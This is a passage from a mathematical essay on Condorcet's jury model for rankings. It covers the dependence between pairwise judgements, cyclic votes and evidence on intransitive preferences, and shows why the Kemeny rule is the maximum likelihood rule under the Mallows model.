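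With four alternatives, for example, a voter might always put a and b above c and d but be unsure about the order within each half. If this voter is right about a and b with probability 0.6, and independently right about c and d with probability 0.6, the possible votes are:

- a, b, c, d with probability 0.36;
- b, a, c, d with probability 0.24;
- a, b, d, c with probability 0.24;
- b, a, d, c with probability 0.16.

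The voter can err on only two of the six pairs. In general, with m alternatives, a voter can err on at most m/2 pairs, rounded down. With ten alternatives, that is five of the 45 pairs, which leaves the voter at most 32 of the 3.6 million possible rankings to choose from. It is hard to think of a real jury like this. Someone who sometimes reverses neighbouring candidates will presumably do so in more than one place, and will sometimes misplace a candidate by two positions.

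The conflict arises only between comparisons that share an alternative. A voter can be fallible on every pair and still have independent judgements on a against b and on c against d. This happens if the voter ranks the alternatives by scores whose random errors are independent of each other. *Permutations from ranking independent random variables* (2026) observes that such a voter's orderings of separate sets of alternatives are independent. In Marden's example of a ranking model that follows an axiom proposed by R. Duncan Luce, the probability of preferring Coke to Pepsi doesn't depend on whether the person prefers 7-up to Sprite.

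But this recovers only a small part of C2. Four alternatives form six pairs, and there are 15 ways to choose two of those pairs. The two pairs have no alternative in common in only three of the 15 cases. With three alternatives, any two pairs share an alternative.

### How much dependence a ranking requires

A consistent but fallible voter can't have independent comparisons, and we can use correlation to measure how far from independent they must be. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent variables. For two comparisons that are each right with probability p, it equals (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where q is the probability that both are right. A positive correlation means that a voter who is wrong about one pair is more likely than usual to be wrong about the other.

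Assume again that the true ranking is a, b, c and that all three comparisons have accuracy p, with p below 1. X, Y and Z then record whether the voter is right about each pair. For a voter who always submits a ranking, the expected value of XY − XZ − YZ + Z is zero. Substituting p² + p(1 − p) · corr(X, Y) for the expected value of XY, and doing the same for the other two products, gives

corr(X, Z) + corr(Y, Z) − corr(X, Y) = 1.

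If the comparisons were independent, the left side would be 0. At least one of the three correlations must be 1/3 or larger in size, because otherwise their sizes would add up to less than 1.

Six equally likely rankings give a simple check. Here p = 1/2. The voter places a over both b and c in two of the six rankings, so the probability that X and Z are both 1 is 1/3, and their correlation is (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 1/3. By symmetry, the correlation of Y and Z is also 1/3. The voter places a over b and b over c in only one ranking, which makes the correlation of X and Y (1/6 − 1/4)/(1/4) = −1/3. The identity then reads 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. Mossel had given the value −1/3 in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009). (The printed proof has the answers on a over b and b over c matching in four rankings and differing in two. It should be the other way round, which gives (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3.)

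A voter who underrates a is likely to place it too low against both b and c, so errors on these two pairs tend to be positively correlated. A voter who underrates b is more likely to rank a over b correctly but get b over c wrong, so errors on those pairs tend to be negatively correlated.

Accurate voters can have correlations of the same size. Here are two voters who always submit rankings and are right about every pair with probability 0.6:

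| Vote | Dependence spread over all three pairs | a and b judged as a block against c |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| a, c, b | 0.16 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| b, c, a | 0.16 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| c, b, a | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| corr(X, Z), corr(Y, Z), corr(X, Y) | 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 | 0, 1, 0 |

The voter in the right-hand column decides whether c is better or worse than the other two, and separately decides the order of a and b. Two of the three correlations are zero. The third, between the two pairs that include c, must be 1 because this voter is either right on both or wrong on both.

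Both voters satisfy C1 and C4, so those two assumptions are compatible, and the contradiction appears only when C2 is added. Without C2, which requires independence across pairs, p no longer determines the probability of a ballot. The two voters in the table have the same accuracy, but one submits the true ranking with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.36. A maximum likelihood calculation therefore needs a further assumption about how a voter's errors are related.

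Highly accurate voters need more dependence between their comparisons than less accurate voters do, even though independent comparisons would rarely lead them into a cycle. A voter who submits rankings can't be wrong about a and c alone. If they place a over b and b over c, they must place a over c, so every error about a and c comes with an error on at least one other pair. When errors are rare, this makes the judgements strongly correlated. Because the probability of being wrong about both pairs can't be negative, corr(X, Y) can't be lower than −φ. The other two correlations must therefore add up to at least 1 − φ. At p = 0.9 this is 8/9, so at least one of them is 4/9 or more.

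A voter's memory is one possible source of this dependence. Rubinstein and Segal consider a person who compares alternatives by drawing a random value for each. If all values come from the same uniform distribution and the person draws new ones for every comparison, the probability of a cycle among three alternatives is 1/4. If the person remembers the values from the previous comparison but not from the one before it, the probability falls to 1/12. If each alternative keeps the same value throughout, cycles are impossible because the values form a ranking.

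### Why independence between voters survives

C4 applies to each ballot separately. The proof concerns a single voter's comparisons and does not restrict how different voters are related. If one voter places a over b, another places b over c and a third places c over a, each can still complete a consistent ranking.

We can construct a group that satisfies C1, C3 and C4 by choosing either column of the last table and drawing each voter's ranking from it separately. Any comparison by one voter is then independent of any comparison by another, even when the two pairs share an alternative. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* states this for voters who choose among the rankings with equal probability, but the reasoning depends only on the separate draws, so it holds for any other probabilities.

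On each single pair, such a group is the jury of the two-option theorem. With 101 voters and p = 0.6, the majority is right about a and b with probability 0.979, whichever column the rankings come from. But the vote totals on different pairs remain dependent, and adding voters doesn't weaken the dependence. With n independent voters, the covariance between two totals and the variance of each total are n times their values for one voter, so the correlation is the same for any n. In the left-hand column, the number of votes for a over b and the number for a over c have a correlation of 1/3.

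## Keeping independence and allowing cyclic votes

The simplest way to make Condorcet's model consistent is to drop C4, the requirement that each vote be a ranking. A vote can then be any tournament, and if a voter's answers form a cycle, they count like any other answers. The truth is still a ranking, and so is the result of the vote. Young derived the Kemeny rule in this setting, and Grossi gives a proof for voters who submit tournaments. Elkind and Shah have also studied a model in which the truth may be cyclic.

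### Each pair as a separate jury

Without C4, n people voting on M pairs make nM independent judgements, each correct with probability p. The number of correct votes on each pair has the same binomial distribution as in the theorem for two options. Unlike the totals from voters who submit rankings, the totals for different pairs are independent, so a majority that is wrong about a and b is no less likely to be right about a and c.

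The likelihood is also an exact product. In Young's example with 13 voters, if a, b, c is the true ranking, the vote totals have probability

C(13, 8) · C(13, 11) · C(13, 6) · p^25 (1 − p)^14.

The three coefficients count the ways to divide the judgements among the voters. There are about 172 million such ways, and all of them are possible if voters may submit cycles.

The likelihood does not depend on which voter made which comparison. Thirteen people who judge three pairs each provide the same evidence as 39 people who judge one pair each. An organiser could therefore guarantee independence across pairs by giving each pair to a separate panel of independent voters. Each voter would judge only one pair, so none could contradict themselves. However, this takes a lot of people. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so 450 people would provide only ten votes on each pair.

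More often, the same people judge all the pairs, one at a time. Researchers in psychology and sensory testing often collect comparisons this way, partly because they can't tell from a ranking whether someone's judgements conflict.

### Why a careful voter might submit a cycle

Grossi admits that allowing intransitive opinions feels odd, but he gives a reason to allow them, which he credits to Truchon: a voter's best estimates for the separate pairs need not form a transitive ranking. Suppose that the evidence leaves a voter with three equally probable rankings: a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. These are the rankings from Condorcet's paradox, so a voter who gives the more probable answer for each pair will submit the cycle a over b, b over c and c over a.

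The voter can see that the cycle contains an error, but two of its three answers are right whichever of the three rankings is true. If the voter submits a, b, c instead, all three answers are right if that ranking is true and only one is right otherwise, an average of 5/3 compared with 2 for the cycle. The ranking is better for a voter who wants the whole order right, because it has a one in three chance of being correct and the cycle has none.

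This is a good argument against C4, but it doesn't support C2. All three answers depend on the same evidence, whereas independent errors require something like fresh evidence for each pair. A taster who gets fresh samples for every comparison may come close to this, but a member of a hiring committee who reads each application once will not.

### Pairwise-independent models

Xia and Conitzer, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders*, extend the idea to voters who leave some pairs undecided. In what they call a pairwise-independent model, a vote can place the first alternative of a pair higher, place the second higher, or leave the two incomparable. The probabilities of these results depend on the correct outcome, and given that outcome, the results for different pairs are independent.

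Taking logarithms turns the product of the probabilities into a sum, so maximum likelihood becomes a points system. For each judgement on a pair, every possible outcome receives points equal to the logarithm of the judgement's probability if that outcome is correct. The outcome with the most points wins. Xia and Conitzer call such rules pairwise scoring rules. The Kemeny rule is one of them. In Condorcet's model, a ranking receives log p for each pairwise vote that agrees with it and log(1 − p) for each that disagrees.

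The outcome can also be a single best alternative. Suppose that the best alternative wins each of its comparisons with probability p, and that voters toss a coin between any two others. The alternative most likely to be best is then the one with the highest Borda score, which is the total number of pairwise votes it receives. Xia and Conitzer prove that when the possible outcomes are the alternatives themselves, the Borda rule is the only pairwise scoring rule that treats all alternatives alike. For votes without missing comparisons, this is because the hypothesis that x is best does not distinguish y from z. A model that treats y and z alike must therefore give them equal chances of winning the comparison between them.

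They also prove that a wide range of rules based on the sizes of pairwise majorities are maximum likelihood rules for some pairwise-independent model, which gives each rule a natural extension to incomplete votes. But because so many rules are optimal under some model with independent comparisons, this optimality is a weak reason to choose any one of them. To defend the Kemeny rule on these grounds, one has to argue that Condorcet's particular model describes the voters.

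### Applying the rule to rankings

Xia and Conitzer define their rules on a domain that includes cyclic votes, then apply them to the transitive rankings in that domain. In most elections, however, voters must submit rankings, so the model assigns positive probability to cyclic votes that they cannot cast.

Young's 13 voters show how badly the model can fit such an election. Of the 172 million ways to divide the judgements among them that give the same pairwise totals, only 36,036 give every voter a ranking. The model makes all 172 million equally probable, whatever p and the true ranking are, so the chance that all 13 votes are rankings, given the totals, is about 1 in 4,800.

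Maximum likelihood uses only the probabilities of the votes that people actually cast. If voters could have submitted cycles but happened not to, it therefore doesn't matter that the model also allows cyclic votes. It does matter if they had to submit rankings, because a voter whose judgements form a cycle must then submit a ranking instead. This makes some rankings more probable, by an amount that depends on how the voter chooses a ranking.

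Suppose that voters with cyclic judgements choose one of the three comparisons at random and reverse it. Each of the three reversals produces a different ranking. If the true ranking is a, b, c and p = 0.6, the probabilities change as follows:

| Ranking | Wrong comparisons | Before reversals | After reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| a, c, b and b, a, c | 1 | 0.144 each | 0.176 each |
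| b, c, a and c, a, b | 2 | 0.096 each | 0.144 each |
| c, b, a | 3 | 0.064 | 0.096 |

Before the reversals, each additional error multiplies a vote's probability by 2/3. Afterwards, the second error multiplies it by only 9/11. The Kemeny rule counts all disagreements equally, so it can now select a ranking that is not the most likely one. Suppose two of nine voters submit a, b, c, three submit a, c, b, and four submit b, a, c. The majorities place a over b by 5 to 4, b over c by 6 to 3, and a over c by 9 to 0, so the Kemeny rule selects a, b, c. But b, a, c is 1.23 times as likely. If it is correct, the three voters who submitted a, c, b made two errors each, but the second error reduces a vote's probability less than the first.

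A rule derived for tournaments therefore need not be optimal for rankings. The Kemeny rule does remain optimal if voters discard cyclic judgements and start again, since this raises the probabilities of all rankings by the same factor. Grossi also justifies the rule without a noise model. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest total swap distance to the ballots, which makes it the closest consensus. This justification applies directly to rankings, but it supports the Kemeny ranking only as a compromise and gives no reason to think it is true.

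### Random and systematic cycles

How often do people's comparisons form cycles? In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, sets of three alternatives whose comparisons form a cycle. The count doesn't require checking every triple. An alternative that wins s comparisons is at the top of s(s − 1)/2 transitive triples, and every transitive triple has exactly one top. For m alternatives, therefore,

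circular triads = m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2,

where the sum runs over all the alternatives. Five alternatives form ten triples. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair will produce 2.5 circular triads on average, and the most that anyone can produce is five. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 if there are no circular triads and 0 if there are as many as possible.

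In Condorcet's model, the expected share of circular triads is p(1 − p), where p is a voter's accuracy on each pair. Voters with p = 0.6 therefore produce almost as many as people who toss coins (24% compared with 25%). If voters with a known accuracy p consistently produced a share smaller than p(1 − p), their errors on different pairs would not be independent.

The model allows cycles that come from scattered errors, but not systematic cycles, which the same voter tends to repeat. If a voter usually places a over b, b over c, and c over a, they are usually wrong about at least one pair, whatever the true ranking is. This violates C1, so the model excludes such voters even without C4. In a large group of them, the majority relation will almost certainly be the same cycle.

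Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce systematic cycles. He used five gambles, whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected some people to ignore small differences in probability, so that they would choose the larger prize when two gambles were close together but the better odds when they were far apart. He selected eight of 18 Harvard students who showed signs of this pattern. Each then chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. For six of the eight, the more frequent choices on each pair formed a cycle. One student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when the gambles were neighbours, but chose the smallest prize over the largest 85% of the time.

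Tversky's second experiment is closer to the work of a hiring committee. Students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Of 36 students, he selected 15 who tended to disregard small differences in intellectual ability and go by the other two scores. When these students compared five new applicants, about 31% of the triples were cyclic. Tversky estimated 20% for choices that were transitive apart from random variation. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. Disregarding a small difference in an unreliable score is reasonable, but several small differences can add up to a large one, and the voter then goes by intellectual ability instead.

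### Changing rankings and later evidence

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute that such data show intransitive preferences. A person's ranking may change from one choice to the next, as in the procedure that Rubinstein and Segal studied. Their example is an academic who meets her student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building each day, so her choices over the week can form a majority cycle even though she always applies the same criterion.

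To test this explanation, they use the triangle inequality. If every choice comes from some ranking, then

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Any ranking that places x over y and y over z also places x over z. The probability that a ranking places x over z is therefore at least the probability that it places x over y plus the probability that it places y over z, minus 1. By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from the model of changing rankings. In other studies, only four of 107 sets of group data did so, about as many as chance alone would produce.

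Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 students, whom they did not screen. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets of five. Two sets had cash prizes and the third had prizes such as film rentals. Only one student violated the model significantly, in both cash sets.

People's votes could still contain cycles despite these results. Voters in Condorcet's model always satisfy the triangle inequality, whatever their accuracy, and still produce cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues also counted cycles by combining each student's first choices on all the pairs, then their second choices, and so on. The counts add up to 905 cyclic triples out of 10,800, or 8.4%. The rate was about 11% in the cash sets and under 3% in the other set. People whose rankings change between choices could easily produce cycles at this rate.

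The statistical test assumes that each student's choices were independent. The experimenters made this more plausible by putting other gambles between the repetitions, but voters in an election would not normally have such breaks between choices. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions the approach, which models people as drawing a new preference for every choice. The main alternative is that people keep the same preferences for a while and make errors in expressing them. If jurors kept a mistaken ranking in mind like this, their errors on different pairs would be related, and C2 would fail even if they judged the pairs one at a time.

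The dispute about systematic cycles has continued. Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, note that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on his evidence. They reviewed six replications and found many individuals whose more frequent choices formed predictable cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices.

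In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate systematic cycles from errors. People choose most slowly, and are most likely to make errors, when they find two options almost equally good. A cycle caused by errors should therefore include at least one slow choice. But in two existing data sets, 54% and 90% of the cyclic patterns consisted entirely of fast choices. A stricter test that assumes no particular model of errors also found a substantial number of systematic cycles. In the most frequent ones, as in Tversky's, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them in one large step. This is strong evidence that some people have systematic cycles, at least when they must weigh one attribute against another.

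Almost all of this evidence concerns preferences, which have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. Systematic cycles also occur in judgements of fact, although the evidence is thinner. Tversky cites some evidence of predictable cycles from a 1962 study by Morrison, in which people judged relative numbers, and a striking case from Shepard's 1964 work on the pitch of tones.

In *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons*, Barrett had people judge weights, samples of handwriting and the truth of various propositions, both by ranking them and by comparing them in pairs. The average orders from the two methods had a mean correlation of 0.987. The weights have a true order, and both averages correlated equally well with it. Allowing people to submit cycles therefore made almost no difference to the group's results. Individual cycles may still have been common,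 because random ones would largely cancel out in the average.

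## Keeping rankings by discarding cyclic votes

Most elections accept only rankings. To meet this requirement (C4), one can suppose that each voter judges the pairs independently but starts again whenever the answers form a cycle. Every vote is then a ranking, and different voters remain independent (C3), but independence across pairs (C2) fails because voters discard cyclic combinations of answers. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) present this in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* as one of two ways to understand Condorcet's proposal. The other is to count the cyclic votes.

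### The discard-and-repeat procedure

The voter follows three steps:

1. Judge every pair independently, choosing the better alternative with probability p.
2. If the answers form a ranking, submit it.
3. If they contain a cycle, discard all of them and go back to step 1.

A draft is the set of answers from one pass through step 1. Drafts follow Condorcet's model without C4, so a particular draft with d wrong pairs out of M has probability p^M · φ^d, where φ is the error ratio (1 − p)/p.

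Let q be this probability for one particular ranking, and let c be the probability that a draft forms any ranking at all. The voter submits the ranking in question after the first draft with probability q, after the second with probability (1 − c)q, after the third with probability (1 − c)²q, and so on. These add up to q/c. We already have a formula for c, from working out how rarely independent comparisons form a ranking. It is p^M · Z, where

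Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

The factor p^M cancels, which leaves

P(vote) = φ^d / Z.

This is the Mallows model, which *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) derives in much the same way. The probability of a ranking depends only on how many pairs it gets wrong, and each additional wrong pair multiplies the probability by φ. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of the m! rankings add up to 1.

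At p = 0.6, a voter with ten alternatives would need about 2.3 million drafts on average.

Condorcet wanted to discount self-contradictory votes. If the organisers discard cyclic ballots and nobody votes again, the remaining ballots also follow the Mallows model, but there are fewer of them. Discarding the cyclic ballots loses some evidence about the true ranking. At p = 0.75, for example, the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a is three times as likely when the true ranking is a, b, c as when it is c, b, a, because it contains one error in the first case and two in the second.

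### Three alternatives and 64 drafts

At p = 0.75 the error ratio is 1/3, and the probabilities for three alternatives are easy to write as whole numbers. If the true ranking is a, b, c, then 64 drafts will on average consist of the following:

| Draft | Wrong pairs | Drafts out of 64 | Probability of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 27 | 27/52 = 0.519 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 9 | 9/52 = 0.173 |
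| b, a, c | 1 | 9 | 9/52 = 0.173 |
| **cycle**: a over b, b over c, c over a | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 3 | 3/52 = 0.058 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 3 | 3/52 = 0.058 |
| **cycle**: b over a, a over c, c over b | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 1 | 1/52 = 0.019 |

Of the 64 drafts, 12 are cyclic, and discarding them leaves 52. Each pair is right in 48 of the original 64, or 75%. Nine of the 12 cyclic drafts, also 75%, correctly place a over b, so discarding them leaves the accuracy on that pair at 39/52, or 75%. The same is true of b and c. But nine of the 12 wrongly place c over a, so discarding them raises the accuracy on a and c to 45/52, or about 86.5%.

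So p is no longer the accuracy on every pair, and C1 fails along with C2. The accuracies are unequal because of the way these voters get rid of their cycles. Requiring rankings does not by itself make them unequal, since the voters we saw earlier always submit rankings and are right about every pair with probability 0.6.

The same numbers show how the pairs depend on each other. Of the 39 votes that are right about a and b, 27 (69%) are also right about b and c. Of the 13 that are wrong about a and b, 12 (92%) are right about b and c. An error on one of these pairs makes an error on the other less likely, because a voter who makes both errors has to reverse the whole ranking.

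The Mallows formula can fail if the voter redoes only part of a cyclic draft instead of discarding all of it. Suppose someone judges a against b, b against c, and a against c, repeating only the last comparison until it fits the other two. The six rankings, in the order of the table, then have probabilities of 36, 9, 9, 3, 3 and 4 out of 64. The complete reversal c, b, a is now more likely than b, c, a, which contradicts the formula because b, c, a has fewer errors.

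### From Babington Smith to Mallows

Babington Smith, who introduced the count of circular triads with Kendall in 1940, proposed a general family of ranking models in 1950, according to *On the Babington Smith Class of Models for Rankings* (Joe and Verducci, 1993). Marden writes only that the model "allegedly" appears in the 1950 text. Voters discard cyclic votes and repeat as above, but each pair of alternatives has its own probability. With ten alternatives, there are 45 of these probabilities, and the constant in the denominator is a sum of 3.6 million products.

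The pair probabilities can themselves favour a cycle. In Marden's example, x beats y with probability 0.9, y beats z with probability 0.95, and x beats z with probability only 0.1. A person with these probabilities, like Tversky's students, has usual answers that form a cycle, and would discard 77% of all drafts. In the rankings that remain, x is above z 43% of the time, although x wins only 10% of single comparisons with z. Marden therefore warns that a pair's probability applies to a comparison made on its own, not to the finished ranking.

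In 1957 the statistician Colin Mallows studied several simpler versions. In the best known, every pair has the same p, and the constant simplifies to the product Z. Mallows explained the model with a judge who repeats all the comparisons until they are consistent. Lu and Boutilier point out that this is Condorcet's noise model with the cyclic votes removed, which connects Mallows's work to that of Kemeny and Young.

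The probability p of ranking a pair correctly applies to drafts, and it applies to the submitted votes, which are Mallows rankings, only when there are two alternatives. People often describe the model as if p always applied to the submitted votes. For example, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko write in *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* that in the noise model for the Kemeny rule, a voter ranks each pair correctly with a fixed probability above 0.5. The Mallows parameter φ is also different from the probability of an inversion, meaning a pair in the wrong order, although *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) defines the corresponding parameter that way. When φ = 1, all rankings are equally likely, so a voter gets each pair wrong with probability 1/2. With two alternatives, the probability of an inversion is φ/(1 + φ), which is 1/4 when φ = 1/3.

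The errors in a Mallows ranking are not independent, as the votes in the table above show, although they are sometimes described as independent. The errors in the drafts are. Brandt and colleagues also note that the model violates independence across pairs.

### Why the Kemeny rule is still the maximum likelihood rule

Suppose that n voters submit rankings independently under the Mallows model. If r is the true ranking, the probability of their votes is

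L(r) = φ^D(r) / Z^n,

where D(r) is the total number of pairwise votes that disagree with r. Since φ is below 1, the ranking with the fewest disagreements has the highest likelihood, provided that Z is the same for every possible true ranking. If it weren't, a ranking with more disagreements could still win because its Z was smaller.

Z is the sum of φ^d over all m! possible votes, where d is the number of pairs on which a vote disagrees with the true ranking. This sum is the same whichever ranking is true. For any two rankings r and s, we can rename the alternatives so that r becomes s, giving r's first alternative the name of s's first, and so on down. The renaming turns each vote into a vote, and never turns two different votes into the same one. A vote that disagrees with r on d pairs becomes one that disagrees with s on d pairs. The sums for r and s therefore contain the same terms,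 possibly in a different order, so they are equal.

This argument works because the model treats all alternatives alike. If a and b were easy to tell apart, with an error ratio of 1/9, while the other two pairs kept a ratio of 1/3, the constant would be 130/81 when the true ranking was a, b, c, but 142/81 when it was a, c, b. With 50 voters, this difference alone would multiply the likelihood of a, b, c relative to a, c, b by about 83, so counting disagreements would not be enough.

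When Z is constant, the Kemeny rule selects the most likely ranking, just as in Condorcet's model with cyclic votes. For a given φ, the relative likelihoods of the rankings are also the same in both models. For Young's 13 voters at φ = 2/3, the likelihood of each of the six rankings is about 35 times what the original calculation gives, so the probability of the ranking a, b, c after the vote is still 55.0%.

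Young's conclusion is therefore correct for voters who discard their cyclic drafts, although his calculation wrongly assumes that their votes are independent. Discarding changes both the probabilities of the individual votes and the relation between φ and a voter's accuracy. That relation is easiest to work out by building the rankings without any discarding.

### Building a ranking from independent insertions

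The formula for Z came from inserting the alternatives into a list one at a time, from the truly best to the truly worst. Lu and Boutilier describe a way to draw rankings with the same steps, called repeated insertion, which they credit to Doignon and colleagues (2004). The j-th alternative goes above exactly u of the better ones already in the list, causing u errors, with probability

φ^u / (1 + φ + … + φ^(j−1)),

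regardless of how the earlier alternatives are arranged.

With φ = 1/3 and the true ranking a, b, c, the list starts with a. Then b goes below a with probability 3/4 and above it with probability 1/4. Next, c goes to the bottom with probability 9/13, to the middle with probability 3/13, and to the top with probability 1/13. The ranking a, b, c has probability 3/4 × 9/13 = 27/52, and c, b, a has probability 1/4 × 1/13 = 1/52. Both probabilities are the same as before.

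This method works for any number of alternatives. Each wrong pair contributes one factor of φ, at the step when the worse of the two alternatives goes in, so the numerators multiply to φ^d and the denominators to Z. Every run produces a ranking, so a computer can draw Mallows rankings of ten alternatives without generating millions of drafts.

Unlike independent comparisons, independent insertions cannot contradict each other. For three alternatives, the insertion steps have 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of results, one for each ranking.

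The relative rank of an alternative is its place among a chosen set of other alternatives. These sets can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each alternative in a set to the one being ranked. Pérez (2026), in *Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings*, proves that every combination of relative ranks is possible if and only if the graph has no directed cycle. Repeated insertion meets this condition because all arrows run from earlier alternatives to later ones. Condorcet's comparisons form a cycle because they place b relative to a, c relative to b, and a relative to c.

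A jury can't directly use insertion to make its judgements independent, because the alternatives have to be inserted in the order of the true ranking, from best to worst or from worst to best, and the jury doesn't know that ranking. If b is inserted last, after a and c, its position depends on how a and c were ranked. In the example with φ = 1/3, b falls between the other two in 27 of the 45 votes that place a over c, but in only one of the seven that place c over a. The independence is a useful mathematical property of the model, but election organisers can't turn it into a voting procedure.

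### Accuracy on pairs that are further apart

Suppose alternative x is k places above alternative y in the true ranking. How likely is a Mallows voter to rank x above y?

We insert the alternatives worse than y only after x and y are in place. They don't change the relative order of x and y, so we can leave them out. Inserting from worst to best gives the same probabilities. The alternatives better than x then go in last, so we can leave them out too. This leaves k + 1 alternatives, of which x is truly the best and y the worst.

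First arrange all of them except y, inserting x last. It ends up below u of the other k − 1 with probability φ^u / (1 + … + φ^(k−1)). Then insert y, which ends up above t of the k alternatives in the list with probability φ^t / (1 + … + φ^k), whatever u is. There are k − 1 − u alternatives below x, so y stays below x if t is no larger than that, which means that u + t is at most k − 1. A total of u + t = s can arise in s + 1 ways. The probability of a correct comparison is therefore

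(1 + 2φ + 3φ² + … + kφ^(k−1)) / [(1 + … + φ^(k−1))(1 + … + φ^k)],

which for φ below 1 simplifies to

(k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k).

For neighbours, k = 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + φ), which is p. For a and c in the example, k = 2 and it gives 45/52. The accuracy increases with distance:

| Places apart in the true ranking | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
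| 2 | 0.663 | 0.865 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 0.721 | 0.935 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.988 | 0.9999 |
| 9 | 0.936 | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 |

The total number of alternatives doesn't appear in the formula, so adding a very bad candidate to the list doesn't change how well voters compare the two best. Marden mentions a related property, complete consensus, which means that even if we know where a voter has placed all the other alternatives, the better of the remaining two is still more likely to be ranked higher.

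This is more believable than the equal accuracies of C1, but the difference in accuracy between close and distant alternatives comes only from the discarding. In the drafts, all pairs are equally hard to compare.

Anyone who estimates p from submitted rankings has to allow for the effect of discarding cyclic votes. With ten alternatives and p = 0.6, the drafts judge 60% of pairs correctly on average, but the submitted rankings judge about 74% correctly. Someone who used 0.74 as p would still choose the same Kemeny ranking but would be far too confident in it. If one ranking led another by ten agreeing votes, they would calculate odds of about 37,000 to 1 in its favour, when the correct odds are about 58 to 1.

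### Does anyone form a ranking this way?

Real voters don't rank ten candidates by comparing all 45 pairs separately and starting again two million times because the results keep forming cycles. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call the model "somewhat unrealistic" and attribute its wide use partly to the convenience of a single noise parameter. Truchon and Gordon discard cyclic votes in their simulations for practical reasons, but admit that modelling the rankings directly might have been more satisfactory.

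More realistic ways of forming a ranking can give different probabilities. Marden describes a sequence of comparisons that never produces a cycle. The voter compares a with b, then compares c with the winner, and compares c with the loser only if the winner also beats c. With p = 0.75 and the true ranking a, b, c, the ranking c, a, b has probability 12/64 and a, c, b has probability 9/64, although c, a, b contains one more error. This happens because c needs to win only one comparison to take first place. El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) builds a class of models on the idea that people sort alternatives through fallible comparisons. If voters behave like this, the argument for the Kemeny rule no longer applies, because it assumes that each additional error reduces a ranking's probability by a constant factor.

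However, one can defend the Mallows formula without assuming anything about drafts. If votes with the same number of wrong pairs (the same swap distance d from the true ranking) are equally likely, and each additional wrong pair multiplies a vote's probability by the same factor φ < 1, then a vote at distance d has probability φ^d / Z.

There is an argument for assuming a constant factor. Suppose we know only how many pairs voters get wrong on average. Marden explains that one can then choose the distribution that has this average and is otherwise as close as possible to making all rankings equally likely. If closeness is measured by entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, the result is the Mallows model. The model is a reasonable default when there are no data on which mistakes voters make, but the argument gives no reason to think that real errors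 follow it.

A more natural procedure can give the same probabilities. In a model by Fligner and Verducci, which Marden describes, the voter chooses which alternative to rank first, then which of the rest to rank second, and so on. In the Mallows case, the probability of a choice is multiplied by φ for each better alternative that the voter passes over. With φ = 1/3, the voter ranks a first with probability 9/13, b with probability 3/13 and c with probability 1/13, and then orders the other two correctly with probability 3/4. Many people fill in a ballot from the top, so the objection to drafts doesn't show that the formula itself is unrealistic.

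The defence by distance leaves open which distance to use. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis considered the number of wrong pairs the most practical choice. Elkind and colleagues add that this distance gives the Kemeny rule two matching justifications, since the Kemeny ranking is both the closest to the votes and the most likely to have produced them. They show that plurality voting and the Borda rule lack such a matching pair of justifications.

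But other distances are possible, and they can change the result. In the earlier example with nine voters, two submit a, b, c, three submit a, c, b, and four submit b, a, c. Counting wrong pairs, a, b, c has a total distance of 7 from the votes and b, a, c has 8, so a, b, c is more likely under the Mallows model. The Hamming distance instead counts how many alternatives are in the wrong place. The totals are then 14 for a, b, c and 13 for b, a, c. If each misplaced alternative reduced a vote's probability by a constant factor, b, a, c would be the most likely ranking, but the Kemeny rule would still select a, b, c.

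## Letting accuracy depend on how far apart the alternatives are

A skating judge may hesitate between the two best performances but will rarely place the worst one above the best. Condorcet's model doesn't capture this, because under C1 a judge is equally accurate on every pair. In the Mallows model, accuracy does rise with the distance between two alternatives in the true ranking, but only because cyclic drafts are discarded.

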